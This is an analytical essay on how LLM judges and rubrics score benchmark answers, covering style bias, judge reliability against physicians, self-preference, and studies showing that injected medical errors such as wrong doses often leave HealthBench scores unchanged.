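Critics of general benchmarks often complain that AI judges reward long, heavily formatted answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown with headings, bold text and lists. On 30 pairs that two people also judged, four of the AI judges preferred markdown 73% to 97% of the time. The people preferred it 57% of the time, and the fifth AI judge, GPT-4o, 53%. Thirty pairs are too few to show whether people have a preference, but the gap between the people and most of the AI judges is large.

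Arena-Hard's developers try to correct for this by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma\cdot x)}}$$

Here *x* contains the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and γ is the judge's estimated preference for each. The adjusted ranking uses only the β values. For example, if a model wins 60% of comparisons, the exponent is about 0.41. If style accounts for 0.30 of that 0.41, the adjusted win rate is about 53%.

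Li and colleagues tested this on the 2024 benchmark by telling Llama 3.1 70B to change its style.

| Instruction to the model | Score without style control | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Avoid markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for more detail raised the score by 9 points without the control and lowered it by about 2 with the control. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the adjusted score through length or markdown. But the control also put the markdown version 7 points behind the ordinary one, when the two had scored nearly the same without it. The instruction to use markdown may have made the content worse, or the control may overcorrect, which would unfairly penalize a model that uses headings because a long manual needs them.

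In recent training experiments, style explained some of the gains but didn't change which method won. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that controlling for style cut 2.4 to 2.9 points from the Arena-Hard win rates of models trained on open-ended prompts but didn't change their ranking. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a training method's lead on Arena-Hard v2 remained under length control and with a different judge.

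Controls have had larger effects on rankings from human votes. When LMSYS (2024) introduced style control on Chatbot Arena, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In July 2026, switching style control on or off still changed the ranks of several prominent models on Compar:IA, a French voting site. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) warns that a more plausible ranking doesn't validate the control, because people's idea of what is plausible comes partly from other benchmarks.

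A neutral standard for checking these corrections is hard to find. Li and colleagues report that Arena-Hard's agreement with Chatbot Arena rose from 94.4% to 98.6% with style control, but they applied the same control to the human votes. *SPARD* repeats the 98.6% figure for version 2, although it comes from the 2024 version. WildBench's simpler rule turns a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is more than 500 characters longer. The rule hardly changed the correlation with human ratings (0.973 without it and 0.976 with it), but those ratings can't show whether it removed a bias, because voters may share that bias. A model's average answer length alone has a correlation of 0.55 with its rating, though some of that may be because better models give fuller answers.

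### Mistakes that barely lower the score

Correcting for style doesn't add prompts where a mistake would matter. A third of Arena-Hard v2 is creative writing, where a bad answer does little harm. WildBench's filter for toxic conversations may also have removed some in which a careless answer would be dangerous. The dangerous prompts that remain have little effect on a model's average score. If 20 of WildBench's 1,024 tasks were dangerous and a model scored 1 instead of 8 out of 10 on half of them, its average would fall by only 0.07.

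WritingBench has more prompts on serious subjects, with over a third of its tasks in finance, business, politics and law. But it gives its five criteria equal weight and has no penalties. A legal opinion that relies on a repealed statute could score 1 for accuracy and 9 on the other four criteria, for an average of 7.4. On HealthBench or PRBench, the expert who wrote the rubric could have given that mistake enough negative points to cancel most of the credit.

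Arena-Hard instructs its judge to correct mistakes, but the judge can only correct those it detects, and with generic criteria such as "helpful" it can miss serious medical errors. Writing criteria for each prompt solves this only if the writer knows which mistakes are dangerous, and WritingBench uses a language model to write its criteria.

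## Can automated judges apply both kinds of rubric reliably?

A language model usually grades each half of a paired suite, and often the same one grades both. If that judge grades answers to everyday requests more accurately than answers to medical ones, part of any gap between the tested model's two scores comes from the judge. Researchers check for this with a meta-evaluation, which compares the judge's verdicts with those of people who graded the same answers.

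### Measuring a judge

The simplest measure of reliability is how often the judge agrees with a human, but a judge can score well on it without assessing the responses. On HealthBench's consensus criteria, most of the physicians' verdicts are "met", so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with a physician about 77% of the time, as often as the physicians agree with one another.

Macro F1 corrects for this by scoring the two verdicts separately. For each verdict *c*, TP counts the cases where the judge and the human both gave it, FP those where only the judge did, and FN those where only the human did:

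$$F1_c=\frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c+FP_c+FN_c},\qquad \text{macro F1}=\frac{F1_{\text{met}}+F1_{\text{not met}}}{2}$$

The judge that always answers "met" gets 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is only 0.44.

That judge would have a Cohen's kappa of 0. In one test from *Autorubric*, two judges grading research reports agreed on 78.5% of criteria, for a kappa of 0.53. HealthBench's physicians agree almost as often, but their kappa is 0.36.

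For graded marks, researchers often use a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which measures how closely the judge's ranking of answers matches people's. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Because it compares only the order, a judge that marks every answer too harshly can still score 1.

### HealthBench's grader

HealthBench's standard grader, GPT-4.1, scores a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, physicians score between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes an open method for building clinical models, reports an overall macro F1 of 0.672 for physicians and 0.698 for another judge, Google's Gemma-4-31B.

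These judges are therefore about as good as a physician, but that is a modest standard. If two physicians agree 77.5% of the time and each passes 77% of answers, the macro F1 between them is about 0.68, the average of 0.85 for "met" and only 0.51 for "not met". A judge at the same level could be quite unreliable at recognising failures, which matter most in a safety test.

The 0.709 score also covers only the 34 consensus criteria. Most of HealthBench's other criteria each apply to only one conversation. GPT-4.1 may do better on those, since people agree more easily on specific criteria, but the score doesn't measure this.

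Other medical benchmarks also use physicians as the standard. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared its automated grader with three senior physicians. The grader would pass if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval included their average. A grader could therefore pass while doing worse than two of the three physicians.

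### The same judges on both kinds of test

*RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) compares three judges with human ratings on HealthBench and BiGGen Bench. Qwen3-8B is an ordinary language model. Jev is a commercial "decision model", which gives a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. RubriX, the paper's own system, measures how closely an answer matches the description of each score level. The table shows Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

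| Judge | HealthBench | BiGGen Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.441 | 0.526 |
| RubriX | 0.320 | 0.434 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.273 | 0.527 |

All three did worse on HealthBench, but the size of the drop isn't a reliable measure of how much harder medicine is to judge. BiGGen Bench has human marks on a five-level scale, while HealthBench's physicians marked each criterion only as met or not met, which limits the correlation a judge can reach. A judge that gives four answers four different scores in the right order can reach a correlation of 1 if the human marks are all different, but only 0.89 if people passed two answers and failed two, and 0.77 if they passed one and failed three. BiGGen Bench also describes what earns each level for each prompt, whereas Paramasivam and Rajkumar had to add generic descriptions for HealthBench.

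Comparing the judges within each benchmark avoids most of these problems, because all three were scored against the same labels. Qwen3-8B is as good as Jev on BiGGen Bench but far behind it on HealthBench. Someone who used general prompts to choose the cheapest adequate judge could therefore end up with one that is poor at grading medical answers. Law is harder still, as none of the three averaged above 0.07 on legal answers graded by practising lawyers.

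The RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with five older models as judges. The models marked 235 school pupils' essays and answers to 48 specialist biology questions, all of which experts had also marked. The table gives each judge's average distance from the expert mark as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

| Judge | Essays | Biology |
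|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.120 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.131 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.152 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.175 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.263 |
| Non-expert people | 0.159 | 0.187 |

The five judges perform too similarly on the essays to tell apart. On biology, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error is more than twice GPT-4.1's, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. The two larger models do about equally well on both. The evidence covers only a few fields, but it suggests that a strong judge can often handle both halves of a paired suite, and that researchers learn little about how a small judge will do on the expert half by validating it on general tasks.

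### Ranking models and marking answers

A judge can rank models well but mark individual answers badly. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade answers from 32 models to 100 WritingBench tasks. They repeated the grading at 11 randomness settings for the judges, giving 105,600 evaluations. The judges' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.99, but their marks for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.72, or 0.67 on a measure that also penalizes consistent differences in harshness between judges.

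Averaging over 100 tasks removes much of the disagreement, but the choice of models also made agreement easier. Eight of the 32 were raw models not trained to follow instructions, and average marks ran from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10. Almost any judge could rank most of them correctly. Researchers usually want to compare models with much closer scores. In the *Autorubric* test, both judges ranked Google's research system above OpenAI's, but the gap was statistically significant under only one (p = 0.003 against 0.22).

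The judges agreed least about answers from the best models. Song and colleagues think this is because judges rely on surface features, such as fluency and formatting, when there are no obvious flaws. Another possible explanation is that good models' answers probably vary less in quality, which would reduce agreement even if the judges were just as accurate. If the true quality of the answers has variance *V* and each judge makes independent errors of variance *E*, the correlation between two judges' scores is *V* / (*V* + *E*). With *E* at 1, the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.5 when *V* falls from 4 to 1. Under either explanation, a single mark for a strong model's answer is not very reliable.

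Song and colleagues also tested how much agreement comes from using the same rubric. When each judge wrote its own rubric for a task, the average correlation between judges was about 0.24. When the judges shared only the names of five qualities (content, style, structure, language and creativity) and wrote their own criteria for each, the correlation rose to 0.62. Song and colleagues conclude that the shared structure accounts for 62% of the agreement. However, they used answers from only two models. The result also doesn't show that the agreement is fake, since judges with different rubrics are partly assessing different things, and a rubric is supposed to make them assess the same thing.

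A shared rubric can't ensure that judges grade correctly. One task was to write an investment pitch for an education company in China. Gemini gave a model's pitch 9.9 and Claude gave it 9.3, although China had banned its business, for-profit school tutoring, in 2021. When the judges first had to write down what they knew about the subject, Claude's mark fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9. This step lowered agreement overall. It may have improved the grading, but Song and colleagues had no human marks to compare against, so they can't confirm that.

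### Clearer rubrics, same distance from people

Han and Kim (2026) had human marks for their study, *Agreement Without Alignment*, which tested whether disagreement among judges could show which parts of a rubric need rewriting. Five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google graded a sample of answers. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the clauses the judges disagreed on most and, as a control, the same number of other clauses.

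On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha. This measure resembles kappa but works for several judges and graded scales. Rewriting the other clauses had almost no effect. But the judges' agreement with the experts didn't detectably change (−0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021).

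This is probably because disagreement among judges can show that a clause has two readings, but not which one the experts meant. Suppose a rubric asks for "relevant" detail, and some judges count background as relevant while others don't. Rewriting the rubric to exclude background would make the judges agree, but they would all be wrong if the experts wanted it. A few examples marked by experts could show which reading is correct.

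Rewriting criteria produced no clear gain of either kind on HealthBench. Han and Kim edited only five of its 34 consensus criteria, affecting 15% of the test cases, so they could easily have missed a small benefit. The judges' instructions seemed to matter more. The judges' majority verdict had a macro F1 of 0.619 with HealthBench's official instructions and 0.681 with simpler ones, though Han and Kim hadn't planned this comparison.

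In the preparatory checks, a single negation also led judges from two companies to make a basic error. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer asked follow-up questions and should fail, but then returned "met". GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, gave the same wrong verdict.

### One criterion at a time, or all at once?

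Answers to general instructions can be hard to judge too. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,486 verdicts on whether an answer met one criterion of a general instruction, such as a required format or role. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easier cases but 56.0% on the hard ones, where GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, scored 63.1%.

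The hard cases are those on which four judges still disagreed after a second look, so they don't represent ordinary grading. Their labels are also uncertain, because two models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, set them by agreement. This may partly explain why o3 scored highest, at 84.8%. Human checkers agreed with 85% of a sample of the labels. Even so, GPT-4.1 fell so far short of a perfect score that wrong labels probably don't explain the whole gap.

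When GPT-4.1 explained its verdicts, it scored higher on a mixed sample by judging one criterion at a time (82.2%) than by judging the whole list together (70.4%). Three judges also differed less when they gave a separate, explained verdict on each criterion. Their scores for the same answers from one small model ranged from 62% to 74%, compared with 55% to 80% when each judge graded the answers in a single pass without explanations.

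Dev and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared five methods and recommend the simplest, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a mark in one step. Two others had a model rewrite the instructions, one directly and the other through repeated trials on artificial examples. The fourth split a broad rubric into smaller criteria with calculated weights, and the fifth checked required items one by one.

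The two studies split up different things. An essay rubric describes overall quality, and dividing it into criteria that a model invents can change what it measures. Pan and colleagues' criteria were already separate. The closest match in the RAND report is the set of biology questions, for which experts had listed the items each answer needed. Checking those items separately cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 but slightly raised GPT-4.1's, from 0.120 to 0.144, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It therefore makes sense for HealthBench to judge its separate criteria one by one and for BiGGen Bench to ask for a single mark, though a strong judge may not need to take criteria one at a time.

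### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using several judges would reduce error if they made different mistakes. One might expect this of language models and decision models, because they work so differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this by comparing three small, cheap language models with two similar decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. The test used nine sets of answers with human labels, including HealthBench, student essays, assistant replies and everyday dialogue.

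The language models often repeated the confident errors of Jev and Decider. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident from each of the seven sets with graded marks. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. On HealthBench, the language models also repeated 44.4% of Decider's confident errors, compared with 24.8% expected.

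On all seven graded sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For assistant replies, weighted kappa averaged 0.66 between Jev and the language models but 0.31 between these judges and people.

Some of these errors may not be errors, since on sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes. The raters may also have followed conventions that the criteria didn't mention. On the student essays, people put 36% of marks in the top two levels, while Jev and the language models put at most about 4% there, which may be because the criteria didn't specify how generously to mark. Taking the majority verdict of a panel of judges was never significantly more accurate than using the best single judge.

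### What a judge swap can detect

Many researchers check their results by having a second judge grade the same answers. *Health-SCORE* did this for a method that adds suitable medical criteria to a model's prompt. GPT-5 answered HealthBench questions with and without the criteria, and both GPT-4.1 and o3 graded the answers. Adding the criteria raised the context-awareness score from 0.225 to 0.497 with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and from 0.223 to 0.491 with o3. Across five qualities, the two judges' scores for the same answers never differed by more than 0.012.

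This is good evidence that the gain doesn't depend on some quirk of GPT-4.1. To see what it leaves open, write judge *j*'s score for an answer as its true quality *q*, plus a bias *b* that both judges share, plus the judge's own error $e_j$:

$$g_j=q+b+e_j,\qquad g_1-g_2=e_1-e_2$$

A bias that both judges share affects both scores but cancels out of the difference between them. Suppose a new method makes answers longer without making them better, and both judges give 4 extra points for the length. Both scores will rise by 4 points, and swapping one judge for the other will appear to confirm the gain. Only human grades, or some other measure without the same bias, would show the problem.

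Swapping the judge is more informative when it changes the result, as the 25-point range between Pan and colleagues' three judges shows. Such a change is also a reason not to compare scores from different judges. Gemma-4-31B agrees with physicians about as well as GPT-4.1 does, but *MeditronFO* found that the gap between the two judges' scores varied with the type of criterion, so no single correction could make the scores comparable. It therefore compares models only under the same judge. In a paired suite, swapping the judge could shift one benchmark's scores more than the other's.

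### Judges and their own model family

Dev and colleagues list self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, among the known biases of LLM judges. A judge may also favour answers from other models made by the same company, which often share its training data and style. This bias is a particular problem for paired suites because it could raise scores on both benchmarks.

A judge that gives high marks to a model from its own company isn't necessarily biased, because that model may be better. Suppose an OpenAI judge gives an OpenAI model 80 and a Google model 74, while a Google judge gives them 76 and 78. The judges disagree by 8 points about the gap between the models, but we can't tell from the marks alone which judge is biased. If people rate the OpenAI model 3 points higher than the Google model, then compared with those ratings, the OpenAI judge favours its own company's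 model by 3 points and the Google judge by 5.

The studies above can't measure this bias well. Song and colleagues' three judges graded no models from their own companies, which keeps self-preference out of the results but leaves it untested. In *Health-SCORE*'s swap, OpenAI made both judges and the model that wrote the answers. A constant preference for OpenAI models wouldn't affect the measured gain from the added criteria, since GPT-5 wrote the answers both with and without them, but it would favor GPT-5 in a comparison with another company's model.

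Han and Kim found that three Claude judges agreed more with one another than three small judges from different companies did, with an average weighted kappa of 0.71 against 0.58 on SummEval and 0.41 against 0.38 on HealthBench. This shows similarity rather than favouritism. Some of the similarity may come from model size, because two of the Claude judges were larger.

Self-preference could also distort a before-and-after comparison if training makes a model's answers more like those of the judge's model family. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, for example, OpenAI models wrote the rubrics and judged the practice answers. A judge from another company would check the gains in both medicine and general requests more independently, especially if people also graded a sample of answers from each benchmark.

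## Which serious errors leave a rubric score unchanged?

Suppose Answer A, which tells the man with the tight chest to call an ambulance, also tells him to chew 30 grams of aspirin while he waits. A common dose is 300 milligrams, and a hundred times that could kill him. But none of the doctor's five criteria covers aspirin, so the answer still scores 0.85. Even a perfect judge would give the same score, because it checks only the criteria in the rubric.

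In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often serious errors leave a rubric score unchanged. They compared the rubric scores of answers with and without hallucinations, which they define as statements that sound convincing but are false.

### The same errors under three rubrics

Farrow and colleagues' first test uses MedHallu, a set of medical questions that each come with a correct answer and a plausible false one. The correct answers come from research abstracts, and about half rely on phrases such as "our findings", which would reveal that they are the correct ones. The team kept the 490 pairs whose correct answer makes sense by itself.

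Every answer was scored with three kinds of rubric. The generic rubric has twelve criteria, such as whether the answer is medically accurate. OpenRubrics is a model that writes roughly eight criteria for each question, but it is instructed to state universal principles. RubricHub writes roughly 29 criteria for each question, most of which name a specific fact.

To compare the rubrics, Farrow and colleagues use paired AUROC (AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If $S(a_i^+)$ is the score of the correct answer in pair *i* and $S(a_i^-)$ is the score of the false one, then

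$$\text{paired AUROC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{1}\left[S(a_i^+)>S(a_i^-)\right]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\left[S(a_i^+)=S(a_i^-)\right]\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the correct and false answers score 0.8 and 0.6 in one pair, 0.7 and 0.7 in another, and 0.5 and 0.4 in a third. The pairs count as 1, 0.5 and 1, so the paired AUROC is 2.5 / 3, or 0.83. A value of 1 means that the correct answer always scores higher. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and can occur if the correct answer scores higher as often as it scores lower, or if every pair is tied.

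| Judge | Generic rubric | OpenRubrics | RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.583 | 0.626 | 0.785 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.649 | 0.658 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 | 0.669 | 0.826 |

Specific facts in the rubric helped the weaker judges most. GPT-4.1 apparently has enough medical knowledge to apply "medically accurate" to most answers, and its overall gain from RubricHub could be noise. But on the hardest 195 pairs, RubricHub raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.641 to 0.792. On the same pairs, Qwen3-14B scored 0.397 with the generic rubric, which means it chose the false answer more often than the correct one.

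GPT-4.1 did worse with OpenRubrics than with the generic rubric. The generic rubric has three criteria for factual accuracy, while a list of universal principles may give more weight to qualities such as clarity. The domain-level criteria tested on BiGGen Bench and WritingBench had a similar problem, so making criteria slightly more specific doesn't necessarily help.

RubricHub's rubrics detect errors mostly through the specific facts they name. When Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria, GPT-4.1's result on the hard pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. However, RubricHub had access to the rest of the abstract from which each correct answer came, and a doctor writing a rubric for a new question would not have such a text. This made the test unusually easy for RubricHub, and a small model that only checked whether an answer agreed with that text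 did almost as well.

### Adding one error to an answer

To test real benchmarks, Farrow and colleagues had o3 answer questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, a benchmark built from online medical cases. They then made copies of the answers, each with one added error. They took 13 types of error from research on medical AI and revised them with clinicians' advice. The types include wrong doses, invented studies, missed contraindications (reasons why a patient shouldn't take a drug) and under-triage (advising someone to wait when they need medical attention).

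Two models must first agree that a type of error suits the answer. A third model then makes a small edit that introduces the error, without reference to the rubric. A program checks the size of the edit, and another model checks that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment and that the text still reads naturally. In one answer about a child's ear infection, the edit replaced acetaminophen and ibuprofen with aspirin, which can give children Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous condition.

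Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, and each pair had two reviewers. In 80.3% of reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of pairs. Much of the disagreement was about errors that mislead the reader but may not alter the treatment, such as an invented study that supports a true claim.

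### Mostly ties

Each benchmark's usual judge scored the original and altered answers separately.

| Benchmark | Original scored higher (%) | Tie (%) | Altered answer scored higher (%) | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1 | 57.7 | 11.2 | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1 | 76.6 | 7.3 | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0 | 89.2 | 3.7 | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common outcome on all three benchmarks. When the altered answer won, the cause was probably mostly inconsistent judging. When GPT-4.1 graded the same HealthBench answers again, 13% of pairs had a different outcome. If this noise favors the original and altered answers equally often, subtracting the altered answers' wins from the original answers' wins gives an estimate of how many errors lowered the score. By this estimate, about one error in five lowered the score on HealthBench, one in eleven on LiveMedBench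 and one in thirty on HealthBench Professional.

HealthBench Professional averages 2.2 criteria per question, compared with 11.5 for HealthBench, so its rubrics list fewer facts. OpenAI found that it tracked progress on other internal tests better than HealthBench did, but a benchmark can track general progress and still miss most individual errors.

A better judge helps somewhat. On a similar set of altered HealthBench answers, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the paired AUROC from 0.608 to 0.656, but 51.6% of pairs were still tied.

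The results also depend heavily on the type of error. The table shows eight of the 13 types on HealthBench. Its last column is the share of altered answers whose rubric had no question-specific criterion about the altered content.

| Error | Reviews judging that it could change care (%) | Paired AUROC | No relevant criterion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100 | 0.846 | 24 |
| Wrong treatment | 94 | 0.774 | 45 |
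| Missed contraindication | 94 | 0.761 | 47 |
| Omission of a critical step | 94 | 0.615 | 35 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78 | 0.593 | 41 |
| Wrong dose | 100 | 0.541 | 72 |
| Wrong threshold | 100 | 0.518 | 88 |
| Invented evidence | 50 | 0.516 | 95 |

Wrong doses and thresholds are the most worrying errors in the table. Every reviewer who saw one thought it could change the patient's care, although each type had only 18 reviews. Yet of every 100 answers with a wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target, HealthBench scored about 16 lower than the original, 12 higher and the rest the same. A doctor writing a rubric can foresee that chest pain is urgent, but not which of the many numbers in a long answer will be wrong.

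Invented evidence accounts for 23% of the HealthBench pairs, and reviewers disagreed about how much it matters. Excluding these pairs would raise the overall result only to about 0.62, so they don't explain the weak detection.

Farrow and colleagues added the errors themselves, so these figures don't show how far HealthBench overstates any model's quality. A model might rarely make such errors, or a mistake it makes on its own might affect several parts of an answer and so fail more criteria. The HealthBench sample covers 500 of the 5,000 conversations, and the 13 error types don't include every clinical error. Nobody checked the original answers, so some may already have been wrong. The study shows that if one model makes more dosage errors than another, their HealthBench scores may barely reflect it.

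### Specific or generic criteria?

Farrow and colleagues also measured how well individual HealthBench criteria separate original answers from altered ones. Question-specific criteria that cover the altered content have a paired AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for the 34 generic consensus criteria. Other question-specific criteria score 0.51, about the same as chance. Question-specific criteria therefore do better than generic ones only when they cover the altered content, and for 66% of altered answers none did.

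Adding criteria doesn't solve this by itself. HealthBench questions with longer rubrics had fewer ties but no better paired AUROC, because the extra criteria sometimes favored the better response and sometimes the worse one.

Even 0.61 is low, and one likely reason is that a criterion can name the right drug without stating the dose. An answer that recommends a fatal amount of paracetamol still meets the criterion "Recommends paracetamol". A judge may also fail to apply a criterion that does state the relevant fact. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reversing the meaning of HealthBench criteria changed the judge's verdict in fewer than a third of cases.

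Generic criteria score almost as high as relevant specific ones for wrong treatments (0.67 compared with 0.68), but lower for wrong thresholds (0.50 compared with 0.64). A judge can often identify an unsuitable treatment without a specific criterion, but it is less likely to detect that a target should be 130 rather than 135.

Generic criteria can therefore catch errors that nobody foresaw, but their results depend more on the judge. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with a kappa of 0.75 on question-specific criteria but only 0.31 on generic ones. The choice of judge mattered most for unsupported extra diagnoses, where the paired AUROC for whole rubrics was 0.51 with GPT-4.1 and 0.78 with Gemini.

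It makes sense for a medical rubric to contain both specific and broad criteria. Adding a general benchmark to the suite doesn't have the same effect, because its broad criteria apply only to its own prompts. They can't lower the score of an answer with a wrong insulin dose if only the medical benchmark grades that answer.

### Criteria for known errors

One possible fix is to add a criterion for each known type of error. Farrow and colleagues turned their 13 types into penalties of 7 points each and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the HealthBench answers. It detected 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of wrong treatments, but only 30.8% of wrong doses and 16.7% of wrong thresholds. To apply a criterion for wrong doses, the judge still has to know the right dose.

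The high figure for invented evidence is misleading too. Farrow and colleagues replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, and GPT-4.1 still classified 29 of them as containing fabricated evidence. It sometimes explained that 2026 is in the future. It made the same mistake with eight of ten answers that cited real studies from before 2024, so its knowledge cutoff is only part of the problem. A benchmark with this penalty would discourage models from citing new research.

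Another criterion penalized answers for failing to seek necessary information. GPT-4.1 found this fault in about 45% of the original answers, so the criterion is useless for detecting an added error. Some of those answers may really have had this fault, though.

Other researchers try to find gaps in a rubric before using it. *RubricArmor* (2026) has a model revise the rubric when a deliberately bad answer exposes a defect, with instructions not to add requirements that the task doesn't support. *Rubricon* also starts from a deliberately bad answer, and adds a criterion only if the problem is concrete and the existing rubric wouldn't penalize it. Both methods can add the missing dose or threshold, but only after a model has found that gap.

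### Checking claims against the web

A judge that can look facts up doesn't need to rely on the rubric or its own memory. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 380 pairs of HealthBench answers that the rubric had scored as ties. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, searched Google for each one, and checked whether the results supported it.

It picked out the added error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. It did slightly better on wrong doses. But it also flagged the original text as unsupported in 55.3% of pairs.

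Some of those flags may be correct, since nobody had verified the originals. If they are all false alarms, though, the method isn't much use by itself. If one answer in ten contained a serious error, the check would correctly flag about 8 of every 100 answers and wrongly flag 50, so only about one flag in seven would point to a real error. Farrow and colleagues call the work a prototype and suggest using a more reliable medical source than a general web search. For now, such a check could help a clinician decide which claims to examine, but subtracting points automatically would penalize many sound answers.

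Retrieval can also help when writing the rubric. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) tests rubrics written with retrieval on pairs of nearly identical answers, one of which contains an error. These rubrics separated the answers better than the other rubrics tested, but the correct answer scored higher in fewer than 40% of pairs.

### Reversed meanings and irrelevant filler

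In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (2026) tested a paired suite, HealthBench and the general benchmark WildBench. They damaged answers by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences or adding irrelevant ones, and measured how quickly the scores fell.

Reversing the meaning of sentences lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Scores fall much more when many sentences change, which matters because these results seem to conflict with those of Farrow and colleagues. If the slope is the change in score as the share of reversed sentences goes from 0 to 1, reversing one sentence in twenty would lower a HealthBench score by only about 0.02. A dangerous answer may contain just one false sentence, so a benchmark that penalizes many reversed sentences can still miss it.

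Both benchmarks were much less sensitive to irrelevant additions. Additions often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences to lower the score by even 25%. On HealthBench, this is because filler doesn't remove any content that earns points, and an answer loses points only if the rubric has a suitable penalty. WildBench's judge gives one mark for the whole answer, so it could lower the mark for filler, but apparently it often doesn't. Good scores on both benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a model stays on topic.

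### How human-written and generated rubrics fail

More complete rubrics could in principle fill these gaps, but having experts write them doesn't guarantee completeness. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) had three people look for faults in 85 rubrics for instruction following, coding, creative writing and research. They identified eight kinds of fault. The table shows the share of rubrics with each of six of these kinds.

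| Fault | Human-written (%) | Generated by models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Omits an expected requirement | 47.4 | 36.7 |
| Tests the wrong thing or is too strict | 63.2 | 20.0 |
| Uses subjective terms without explaining them | 52.6 | 86.7 |
| Combines several requirements in one criterion | 26.3 | 60.0 |
| Gives similar scores to answers of different quality | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| Is easy to game | 0.0 | 13.3 |

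Qi and colleagues conclude that generated rubrics are broad but imprecise, while human-written ones are more precise but often too rigid. They recommend having a model draft the rubric for coverage and an expert correct it. This seems sensible, but omissions were common in both kinds of rubric, so the expert also has to look for what the draft leaves out. The percentages are consistent with samples of only about 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics. The two groups also come from different benchmarks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences.

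*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) checked medical rubrics for the same faults. By majority vote of five language models, the rubrics for 89.1% of HealthBench Professional's conversations lack a criterion that the prompt implies. This fits the benchmark's poor detection of added errors, but the figure is rough because the models often disagreed about where the faults were, and no clinicians checked their judgments.

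Dixit and Hosseini also examined criteria that award full points for "at least one of the following". These can hide errors, because an answer that gets one item right keeps all the points even if it gets another wrong. When they split such criteria into separate items and regraded the same answers, scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points. Some of the original wording may have been intentional, since a doctor might think one item is enough.

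Splitting all the combined criteria, including those that required every item, didn't change the ranking of six models on HealthBench Professional. This fault therefore affects models' scores more than their ranking. Missing criteria could affect rankings more if some models make the unchecked errors more often than others, but Dixit and Hosseini didn't test that.

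## Can scores rise across a whole suite while answers get worse?

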